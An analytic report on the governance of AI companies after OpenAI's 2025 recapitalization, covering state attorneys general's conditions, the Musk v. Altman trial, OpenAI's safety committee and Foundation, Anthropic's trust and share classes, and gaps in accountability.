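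California's and Delaware's terms for OpenAI differ more in legal form than in content. California signed an agreement that named a court for disputes, while Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection conditioned on OpenAI's commitments. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings could still sue the nonprofit's directors for breaking their duties, and she told the *Financial Times* that her office was "not shy" about going to court.

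### Arguments for and against the change

OpenAI's main argument is that it needed more capital. In May 2025, Altman wrote that the company needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions. SoftBank's condition supports the claim that investors wanted ordinary shares. But under the old structure, OpenAI had raised more than $10 billion from Microsoft and reached a valuation of $157 billion in October 2024. Investors naturally prefer an uncapped return, so their demand doesn't prove that they would have refused every capped offer. The need for capital is also a stronger argument for removing the cap than for weakening the mission's legal priority. A PBC's certificate could have put the mission first in every decision, and Not For Private Gain asked for this in May 2025.

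OpenAI also says the new structure helps it attract and retain talent. Its rivals can offer ordinary shares with no limit on their value. But the company OpenAI set up in 2019 also gave employees a stake, and the 2023 staff revolt showed how much that stake could complicate nonprofit control. More valuable shares may keep researchers at OpenAI, but they may also give them a stronger reason to resist a board that wants to slow down.

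The third argument is that the change made the charity richer. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", and announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks. Money in 2025 could fund this work when it may be most useful, whereas profits above the caps might have come decades later or never.

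Critics reply that $130 billion should be compared with the value of what the nonprofit gave up, not with the 2% it was said to own before. It gave up its claim on profits above the caps and most of its direct control. The memorandum describes the exchange as "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view to the NFP" (the nonprofit), but outsiders can't check this because they don't know the caps or the size of the warrant. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* also left open how fair the deal was. The nonprofit seems to have become much richer on paper but less likely to receive most of the gains from AGI.

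The objection about conflicted directors is harder to answer. The nonprofit controls the PBC by appointing and removing its directors, but nearly all the people who hold that power also sit on the PBC's board. If they put profit ahead of the mission, they would have to remove themselves. OpenAI replies that shared directors keep the mission and the business together and "avoid fragmented governance". Since the two bodies have the same mission, an honest director may rarely feel torn, but the PBC's directors also have to consider shareholders, except on safety and security. The memorandum does not repeat the simpler, stricter 2019 rule that barred directors with a financial stake from voting on conflicts.

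Class N stock may also protect the people already in charge. Not For Private Gain cites a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover by Musk. If the nonprofit's directors are loyal mainly to the business, their appointment power would mostly shield them and Altman from large shareholders such as Microsoft. That protection could still benefit the public if those shareholders wanted to cut safety work, but the nonprofit's founders described a different kind of control.

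Not For Private Gain called the outcome "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the December 2024 plan. According to index.vn, the principles OpenAI published in 2026 are vaguer than those in its 2018 Charter.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI. In August 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in federal court in California, and that November he added Microsoft as a defendant. He argued that his co-founders had taken the $38 million he donated to a charity and used it to build a business for private gain. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status.

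OpenAI answered that the donations had come with no conditions and that Musk was trying to damage a competitor. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, tried to merge it into Tesla and stopped giving money when they refused. Musk's lawyers compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. They also produced Brockman's old journal, in which he had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out.

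Musk's case against OpenAI depended on when the three-year time limit for his charitable trust claim began. He needed it to have started no earlier than August 2021. OpenAI argued that it began much sooner, because his direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least not known to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had removed the profit caps. His claim about the caps is doubtful, because Altman was still calling the structure "capped-profit" in May 2025. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide the case without a trial, as Daily Journal's *Judge allows Elon Musk's fraud suit against OpenAI to proceed* (2026) reported. She considered the timing a factual dispute for the jury.

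On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. They also found that the claim against Microsoft came too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said a substantial amount of evidence supported it. When the verdict arrived, an expert witness for Musk had just begun explaining how he traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to the donations.

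The jurors answered only the questions about timing, as The Decoder (2026) reported. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) makes the same point. Both sides then made claims that the verdict form doesn't support. OpenAI's lead lawyer said the jurors had found Musk's stories untrue and that OpenAI was a mission-driven nonprofit, while Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves "by stealing a charity".

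Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. News outlets had reported no ruling by early December 2026. Even if he won an appeal on timing, a court would still have to decide whether OpenAI broke a charitable trust. His defeat does not settle whether the 2025 recapitalization was lawful or fair. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were not parties to the lawsuit, and they can still enforce the commitments OpenAI made to them.

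## How nonprofit control of OpenAI worked in its first year

By October 2026, the attorneys general could compare a year of OpenAI's conduct with its promises. California Attorney General Rob Bonta had said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure that charitable assets were used for their intended purpose and that "safety will be prioritized".

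Critics have published two reviews of OpenAI's promises. Not For Private Gain (2026), published in September, went through them one by one. Its five signatories work for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, an advocacy group that had sponsored California's SB 53. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October, was harsher. It apparently came from a separate group, since it mentions a letter that its own writers sent Bonta in May 2026 and cites Not For Private Gain as an outside watchdog. The writers may belong to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition that The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes as led by Orson Aguilar, one of the campaigners who pressed Bonta to intervene.

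Most of the facts in the table come from Not For Private Gain's review, with later events added.

| Promise of October 2025 | Record | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Both headquarters stay in California | OpenAI is still in San Francisco | Yes |
| The nonprofit controls the PBC through Class N stock | It still holds the stock | Yes, on paper |
| Both bodies share one mission, and the PBC publishes the Charter | No announced change, and the Charter is still online | Yes |
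| The nonprofit approves major changes, with notice to the attorneys general | No known event has required either | Untested |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The rule is in the PBC's certificate, but the directors' reasoning is private | Disputed |
| The safety committee can delay or halt releases | Its chair testified to two formal requests for delay | Yes |
| OpenAI keeps reducing risks to teenagers | New protections, which Florida's attorney general calls inadequate in a lawsuit | Disputed |
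| The PBC gives the nonprofit staff and resources | No public sign of staff for oversight | Doubtful |
| A second director serves only the nonprofit | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 | Yes |
| Most PBC directors are independent | Altman is the only manager, but some directors' companies deal with OpenAI | Depends on the definition |
| Independent committees and a conflict-of-interest policy | Neither the members nor the policy was public in September | Unknown |
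| A public report on the mission at least once a year | None by early September | Unclear since then |
| Regular meetings with the attorneys general, and training for shared directors | Both are private | Unknown |

The promises OpenAI has clearly kept mostly concern its legal form, which outsiders can check. It is much harder to see how its directors used their control.

### Who sits on the boards

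In October 2025, OpenAI said that a second Foundation director would move to serving only the nonprofit, which would have left six of eight directors on both the Foundation's board and the company's. Instead, both boards added directors. David Vélez, who founded the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the chief executive of the bank BNY, joined both in July 2026. On September 9, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined only the Foundation's board. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors (82%) now serve on both boards, compared with 75% under the original plan.

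The *OpenAI Report Card* says the Foundation did the bare minimum "at the last minute". It was the minimum, since the memorandum required one more separate director and OpenAI appointed one, but Christiano joined seven weeks before the deadline. The critics also suspect the appointment was a public relations move, because OpenAI was being criticized over the Hugging Face break-in. The timing fits that suspicion, but OpenAI had to appoint somebody by late October anyway, and a company that wanted only good publicity could have picked someone less likely to object to a release.

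If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority and everyone votes, Christiano and Kolter can remove someone from the PBC's board only with the support of four of the nine directors who sit on both boards. Outside the safety committee, Not For Private Gain's review lists no case of the Foundation overruling the PBC. This is consistent with the two boards agreeing on everything, but also with the shared directors never seriously questioning their own decisions.

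Vélez and Vince raise a different problem because both run companies that are OpenAI customers, important enough for OpenAI to profile them on its website. The chief executive of a bank that relies on OpenAI's models needs them to be dependable, so he may care more than a shareholder would about some kinds of failure. But he may also want the next model quickly, and he has little business reason to worry about harm to people who never use it. OpenAI has not explained how the PBC's board decides whether such ties compromise a director's independence.

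### What the safety committee did

The best evidence that nonprofit control has worked comes from the trial in *Musk v. Altman*. In May 2026 Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said the committee's requests for more data had also delayed models many other times, and he reported no pushback.

Kolter testified under oath, but he was also a director of one of the defendants. The quoted testimony also omits the dates of the two requests and the names of the models, which is a larger problem. The committee already had its powers in September 2024, so one or both delays may have come before the recapitalization. The delays show that the committee could slow a release, but not that it was as willing to do so once investors held ordinary shares. There is no public record of the committee stopping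 a release altogether.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training and testing because its Astra model seemed close to a dangerous level of hacking ability. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, classed the model as "Critical" for cybersecurity and required stronger safeguards before release. Executives can take all these steps under the company's own rules, so the steps don't show that the committee used its power.

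Those rules, called the Preparedness Framework, were out of date. OpenAI had promised to review them at least once a year but had not updated them since April 2025, so they didn't mention the committee's power to halt a release. They also didn't set out the safeguards for a model at the critical level, because OpenAI had planned to write those later, before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain complains that the company was improvising. OpenAI announced in August that it would update the framework.

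In May 2026, OpenAI also published a second, narrower framework to comply with California and EU rules. In the first framework, it commits to working with outside testers, but in the second it says only that it "may" seek outside input. Breaking the second can bring penalties under SB 53. A cautious lawyer would advise any company to promise less in a document that a state can enforce, so the difference doesn't prove that OpenAI plans to abandon its stronger promises.

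The committee's lack of staff is a more serious weakness. Its members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 there was no public evidence that anyone at the Foundation worked full-time on overseeing the PBC. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March and still had no chief executive six months later. The PBC must lend it people on request, but if the committee relies on them, they will be judging their own managers.

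Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the trial that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". This division makes sense for technical work, since the nonprofit has no models to test, but it omits the one power over safety that the attorneys general insisted the nonprofit keep.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the committee heard about the earlier warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation. California Attorney General Bonta is also seeking answers in court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the PBC as defendants.

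### Whether OpenAI dropped safety from its mission

The Report Card also accuses OpenAI of having "quietly dropped" safety from its mission during the restructuring. The evidence comes from the mission summaries that US charities include in their annual filings to the Internal Revenue Service. Fortune compared OpenAI's filings and found that the one for 2023 described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The next gave only the aim of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, omitting both "safely" and the phrase about financial return.

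OpenAI had already used the shorter sentence in the 2018 Charter and later in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and it is now the public benefit named in the PBC's certificate. The tax filing is therefore consistent with Clause 3 of the memorandum, under which the recapitalization leaves the nonprofit's mission unchanged. The directors' legal duties come from the certificate, which already stated the mission without the word "safely". OpenAI did stop using the word in one official description of itself, which may reflect a change of emphasis, but the critics are wrong to treat this as a change in its legal purpose.

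OpenAI still says on its website that its mission requires it to advance "AI's capability, safety, and positive impact in the world". But Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar at Tufts University, told Fortune that because neither body's mission mentions safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it."

His objection applies even to the mission-only rule on safety and security. If some of the PBC's directors believe that releasing a medical model now will save more lives than another month of tests, they can vote to release it and sincerely claim to have followed the rule, because faster medicine also benefits humanity. The rule bars them from counting the extra revenue, but it doesn't specify how much risk is too much. An attorney general could argue from the Charter's principle of long-term safety, though it isn't part of the certificate.

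The yearly mission report could show how the directors interpret all this. The first was due around the end of October 2026, but it is unclear whether OpenAI has published it. An article from The Fletcher School points out that the board has wide discretion over the contents. A report full of medical discoveries and free products might therefore satisfy the memorandum. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to cover what counts as a "safety and security" decision, when the committee used its powers, and how shared directors handled conflicts.

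### The Foundation's money

At the end of 2025, the Foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI interests, made up of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). These holdings made it the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's headline for a *New York Times* story, *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 2.5 cents for every $100 it held.

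The comparison makes the Foundation look less generous than it was. The recapitalization closed on October 28, so the Foundation held its new stake for only the last nine weeks of the year. *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (2026), an AI-generated summary by 理财随手记 on the Chinese site Sina Finance, reports that the Foundation gave about $7.6 million in grants in 2024 and gave nearly all of its 2025 money in December, when $40.5 million went to 208 community nonprofits. The Foundation's assets also aren't cash. The shares have no public market, and the $26.8 billion is presumably the value of the warrant, which can't pay out before 2040.

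The 2026 grants are a fairer test. In March, the Foundation announced that it would spend at least $1 billion within a year. 理财随手记 reports that the Foundation approved about that much over eight months, apparently in 2026, and had paid out several hundred million dollars. Some of the largest announced grants are for medical data. Mahajan and Trefethen, who work on the Foundation's science grants, describe more than $125 million of these grants in *Public Data for Health* (2026). One project will measure how the body absorbs possible drugs, and another will try to acquire and publish records from failed drug programs. The University of North Carolina received $40 million for data on cancer vaccines, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026). In October, the Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced another $50 million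 for 163 local nonprofits.

Even $1 billion is only 0.6% of $167 billion. A US private foundation must generally pay out about 5% of its assets a year, which here would be more than $8 billion. The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that the OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation, so it has no minimum payout. A new charity with a few staff would probably waste much of $8 billion if it had to spend it all in its first year. But Taylor had defended the recapitalization partly by arguing that the nonprofit would have money before AGI arrives, and Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would need 25 years to spend the $25 billion it has promised.

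Critics also worry that the charity will cover the company's costs. The medical and community grants are weak evidence of this. The medical data will be public, so OpenAI's rivals can train on it too, and recipients of the community grants can choose any AI product or none. A better example is RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. The Foundation is a founding partner, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have contributed from their businesses. If the Foundation gave $10 million that the PBC would otherwise have given, it would save the PBC's other shareholders $7.4 million, because the Foundation owns 26% of the PBC and would have borne only $2.6 million of the cost. Nobody has shown, however, that the PBC would have contributed to RAISE US.

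### Directors' outside interests

*Musk v. Altman* also revealed what OpenAI's leaders own in other companies. According to the Report Card, which cites court filings and press reports, Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Most of that is a stake of roughly $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company that was in talks in 2026 to sell electricity to OpenAI. Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo also own shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that is one of OpenAI's official partners.

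The Report Card calls this "a pattern of self-dealing". The filings support part of that charge by showing that people had interests on both sides of a deal. Damaging self-dealing would also require that those people influenced the terms, or that OpenAI got a worse deal because of them. OpenAI needs computing power from nearly every supplier it can find, so it might have bought chips from Cerebras no matter who owned the company.

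Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, which is unusual for a chief executive. A chief executive who owns shares in his company loses money when it overpays a supplier. If Altman still has none, he would lose nothing as a shareholder if OpenAI overpaid a supplier he partly owns, and his stake in that supplier would rise in value.

In 2024, before the court filings, *The Wall Street Journal* examined Altman's investments, and Taylor replied for OpenAI that Altman had followed company policy and been open about them. Disclosure to the board helps only if directors without a stake then make the decision. OpenAI hasn't published its conflict-of-interest policy. To judge the Cerebras contract, an outsider would need to know who approved it, whether Altman and D'Angelo stayed out of the decision, and what other suppliers had offered.

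### Why OpenAI put off its public offering

The Report Card argues that the PBC's incentives favor investors and that a year of conduct has proved it. OpenAI's decision to delay its public offering seems to count against this. The company filed confidentially for an offering in June 2026, but in September Altman ruled out listing that year and told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). Early investors and employees usually like a listing because it lets them sell their shares, so a company that obeyed them might have gone ahead.

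Later reports suggested a commercial reason for delaying the IPO. In September OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors were less interested than it expected, and it cut the plan to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had not completed the smaller round by December 1. Annualized revenue had also stayed at about $50 billion for two months, and the quarter was running nearly 20% below internal projections.

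The timing slightly supports Altman's safety explanation, which he gave in September, before the revenue shortfall and the cut to the fundraising plan became public. But he would have known before outsiders did if investors were hesitating. The safety and financial reasons also overlap, because a company that has just lost control of its models must disclose the break-in and the resulting investigations to anyone who buys its shares, and buyers will pay less. Anthropic listed in November, so general fear of AI hadn't closed the market. The delay is therefore weak evidence about who controls OpenAI. Waiting while investors were eager to buy would be much better evidence that the mission came first.

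The Foundation also has a financial stake in the outcome. If it still holds 26%, the cut in OpenAI's valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion lowers the value of its shares by $39 billion. A director who cared only about the charity's budget would dislike caution nearly as much as other investors would.

A public offering could also weaken the nonprofit's control. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract will survive a listing. New shares would reduce the Foundation's percentage stake. If it fell to 20%, other shareholders could remove a PBC director over the Foundation's objection with 83% of their shares, instead of about 90%. OpenAI has separately proposed that AI companies each give the federal government a 5% stake, but it has not said whether its own would come from new shares or from existing ones, including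 the Foundation's.

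## Mission safeguards at Anthropic and other AI companies

Anthropic listed on the stock market on November 19, 2026, while OpenAI was still delaying its offering. Both businesses are public benefit corporations, but no charity controls Anthropic. Its founders and a trust choose its directors through two special shares that carry no claim on profits. The founders of Google and Meta also hold most of the votes in their companies, without any legal duty to a public mission. Comparing these companies helps separate the effect of a legal mission from the effect of voting control.

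### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic has seven board seats and five classes of shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
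| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly suppliers such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic's trust fills four of the seven board seats, although one of its choices needs further approval, according to Zinner. The general vote fills the other three, and the founders can win that vote with their Class F share alone. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warned investors that Class A votes will rarely change the result of a shareholder vote or board election.

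The founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. Each has promised to give away 80% of that stake, and the Class F share lets them do so without losing control. But a majority of the founders must agree on how to use the Class F share. Suppose 60% of the Class A votes favor an investor's proposal. If four founders oppose it, the proposal gets only about 30% of the total vote and fails. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes split the same way as the Class A votes, and the proposal passes.

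The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, only about a third of the board would then come up for election each year, which would slow down a hostile takeover. The Class T share has no end date, so the trust would keep its four seats.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers, describes the trust as a "purpose trust", which trustees run for a stated purpose rather than to benefit particular people. The trustees receive pay but no shares. They choose new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Before appointing anyone, they must notify the board's nominating committee, whose members include Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Nasdaq would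 normally require independent directors on that committee, but it exempts companies with a controlling shareholder.

In October 2026, four of the five trustee seats were filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah runs a global health organization, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke once chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. Anthropic lists AI safety among the trustees' fields of expertise in its prospectus, but Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The four biographies support that view. Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of Anthropic's original trustees.

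An empty seat on the company's board can also weaken the trust. LessWrong forum writer loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

### What the trust can do, and who can overrule it

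Anthropic's prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. To stop a release that Amodei supported, they could advise against it, then replace the directors they had chosen if those directors did nothing. The four new directors could then outvote the other three and order a delay or dismiss Amodei as chief executive, though the founders could still keep him on the board.

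These steps would probably take too long to stop a release planned for next week. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But it isn't clear that the board has to approve a dangerous release. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said he did not think he had seen any explicit rule in the prospectus that leaves such decisions to the board.

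The trust can also lose its powers. Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority grew over time. By late 2025 it was 85% of the votes, with an alternative route that required 75% of the founders' voting stock, according to Longterm Wiki. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) compares Anthropic's structure with OpenAI's. The title refers to the ice cream maker whose independent board sued its owner, Unilever. Fortune (2026) reported that Fried and Reiter, both legal scholars, preferred Anthropic's structure, and described the shareholders' power to end the trust as a "kill switch". This power protects investors who fear that trustees will waste their money, but it makes the trust less reliable as a restraint on those investors.

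The paper came out before Anthropic created the founders' share. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. That makes it harder for outside investors to remove the trust's powers, but it gives insiders a way to do so. Founders and staff know the company well enough to recognize when trustees have made a serious mistake, but they are also the people the trust is supposed to check, and many of them own Anthropic stock. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all the staff took his side, so an employee vote may offer little protection against a popular chief executive.

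### What Anthropic told investors, and what the listing changed

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it is a public benefit corporation, so they had notice that it might give up some profit for its mission. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic understated both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety, partly to sound like a normal company. He also read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. Eleven days after the listing, the company unilaterally delayed a training run, which was more cautious than his reading suggested.

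Anthropic's listing raised a record $81.3 billion, and a private sale added $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). After the banks sold extra shares, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion, by Zinner's account. About $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fell due in the year after September, so for now it can pay those bills without raising more money from investors. OpenAI's need for capital, by contrast, helped persuade it to give up its profit caps. Anthropic's commitments in later years are far larger, so it will need rapid growth, more capital or both.

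The share price creates a different pressure, because a $1 fall takes $240 million off the value of each founder's shares, or $48 million once the founder has given away 80% of them. It also takes about $847 million off Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which holds about 5% of the company. Staff who own shares lose money too, and they may leave if they expect the price to keep falling.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors would pay less for the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Any such discount didn't prevent a record offering. Investors are also used to founders who keep control. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 US technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks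 by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. This may be a selection effect, because the most sought-after companies can insist on such terms.

### Protection or concentration of power

The argument for a public benefit corporation (PBC) is that its directors can refuse money. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). Elon Musk's 2022 offer was so far above what Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they considered him the wrong owner. A PBC's directors could weigh the public's interest against the price. At Anthropic, a buyer would also have to win over the founders, who control the shareholder vote.

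But the same protection prevents outside shareholders from correcting the founders if they are wrong. The founders can outvote investors who demand better safety tests as easily as those who demand faster releases. The founders also helped to select the first trustees, and those trustees and their successors have chosen the rest. Frazier called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

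A third objection is that "public benefit" is too vague to constrain anyone. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure it. If a model were ready but had a small chance of helping someone build a weapon, directors could delay it for humanity's long-term benefit, or release it for the same reason, arguing that a less careful company would otherwise take the lead. Gadinis argued in *Berkeley Law professor* (2026) that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". Delaware law provides very little, since it requires a PBC to report to shareholders on its public benefit only every two years and lets the company choose its own measures.

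### Who can sue a PBC's directors

Only shareholders can sue a Delaware PBC's directors for failing to balance profit, the mission and the interests of people the company affects. They must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's listing made this threshold much easier to meet, because at the offer price of $83, 2% of the company was worth more than $20 billion, while $2 million bought about 24,100 shares. Amazon and Google can sue too, because the rule doesn't require voting shares.

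Customers and people harmed by a model can't use this law, because the directors owe them no duty under it. They can't enforce the trust either. According to the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Anthropic's lawyers wrote that the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough.

A shareholder who qualifies to sue would still find it hard to win. A court will accept a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it and made a choice that at least some sensible people would approve. Companies can usually protect their directors from paying damages for an honest mistake, so a successful plaintiff might get only an order for the company to act differently.

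Shareholders very rarely sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit with its mission. Delaware created this corporate form in 2013, and its courts have published almost no rulings on that question. One likely reason is that a shareholder who sued to force a costly safety measure would pay the lawyers, and winning might lower the share price. An investor who thought Anthropic spent too much on safety could bring the same kind of lawsuit, because directors must also consider financial returns. OpenAI's mission has stronger enforcers, since two state attorneys general can act against its nonprofit without owning any shares.

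### xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped its benefit status by May 2024 without announcing it. In August 2024, Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its mission. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 and went public in June, with special shares that give Musk extra votes.

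xAI had no trust or nonprofit whose consent it needed, so its mission lasted only as long as the people in control wanted it. Anthropic's founders could not drop theirs so easily. In Delaware, a board must approve a change to the charter before shareholders vote on it, and the trust elects most of Anthropic's board.

Google bought the British AI lab DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for more independence, including a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Founders have a much better chance of securing a safeguard before they sell. DeepMind had little bargaining power in these talks because Google already owned it and was paying for its losses, which came to £477 million in 2019.

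Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of the shares. In October 2022, Meta's share price fell by about a quarter in one day, after weak results and a forecast of heavy spending, including on virtual reality. Zuckerberg kept the virtual reality project, but two weeks later he announced 11,000 job cuts. Falling advertising revenue may have forced some of the cuts anyway. Still, the episode suggests that investors can put pressure on a founder they can't outvote, so Anthropic's special shares probably won't insulate it completely from such pressure.

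A company's legal form matters more in court. The investor James McRitchie argued that Meta's directors should consider the harm the company did to the wider economy, because most of its shareholders also own other companies. A Delaware judge dismissed the case in 2024, holding that the directors' duty was to Meta's own value. The directors of a public benefit corporation must consider people outside the company, though few of those people can enforce that duty.

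The table compares four companies. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes at its parent, Alphabet. Stokel-Walker describes how OpenAI decides on releases.

| Company | Who picks the board | Who can stop a release | Who can enforce the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The chief executive, or the Foundation's safety committee | Two attorneys general, through the Foundation; shareholders with at least 2% |
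| Anthropic | The trust picks four directors, the founders three | Management or the board, with no clear rule on when the board must decide | Shareholders with at least $2 million in shares; the trust, by replacing directors |
| Google | Alphabet's shareholders, with Page and Brin holding most votes | Management or Alphabet's board | Nobody, because it has no legally binding public mission |
| Meta | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg holding most votes | Management or the board, both led by Zuckerberg | Nobody, because it has no legally binding public mission |

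## Who can hold AI companies to account, and what is missing

Few outsiders can enforce an AI company's mission, but a company can also be held to account for harm, broken promises and misleading statements. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but his definition works equally well for companies.

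An accountability gap exists when a company's conduct affects people but no single outside body can get the facts, demand an explanation and impose a consequence. The body needs all three powers. A newspaper can question and condemn a company but can't fine it, and an agency with the power to fine can't penalize conduct it never hears about.

### What each forum can do

| Forum | How it learns the facts | What it can demand | What it can impose |
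|---|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general | Complaints, news reports, subpoenas | Documents, even before a lawsuit | Nothing directly, but they can ask a court for penalties and orders |
| Courts | Evidence from the two sides | Documents and sworn testimony | Damages, penalties, changes in conduct |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Complaints and civil subpoenas | Documents and executives' testimony | Binding orders, but usually no fine for a first offense |
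| California under SB 53 | Companies' own reports | Safety plans, incident reports, risk summaries | Up to $1 million per violation, through the attorney general |
| EU AI Office | Companies' documents and its own tests | Information and access to models | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Investors and securities regulators | Prospectuses and company reports | Disclosure of facts that matter to investors | Lawsuits and penalties for misleading statements |
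| The press | Staff, victims, leaked documents | Nothing | Damage to reputation |

Whistleblowers supply facts that several of these forums would otherwise lack. They are not a forum themselves in Bovens's sense, because they can't judge or punish anyone.

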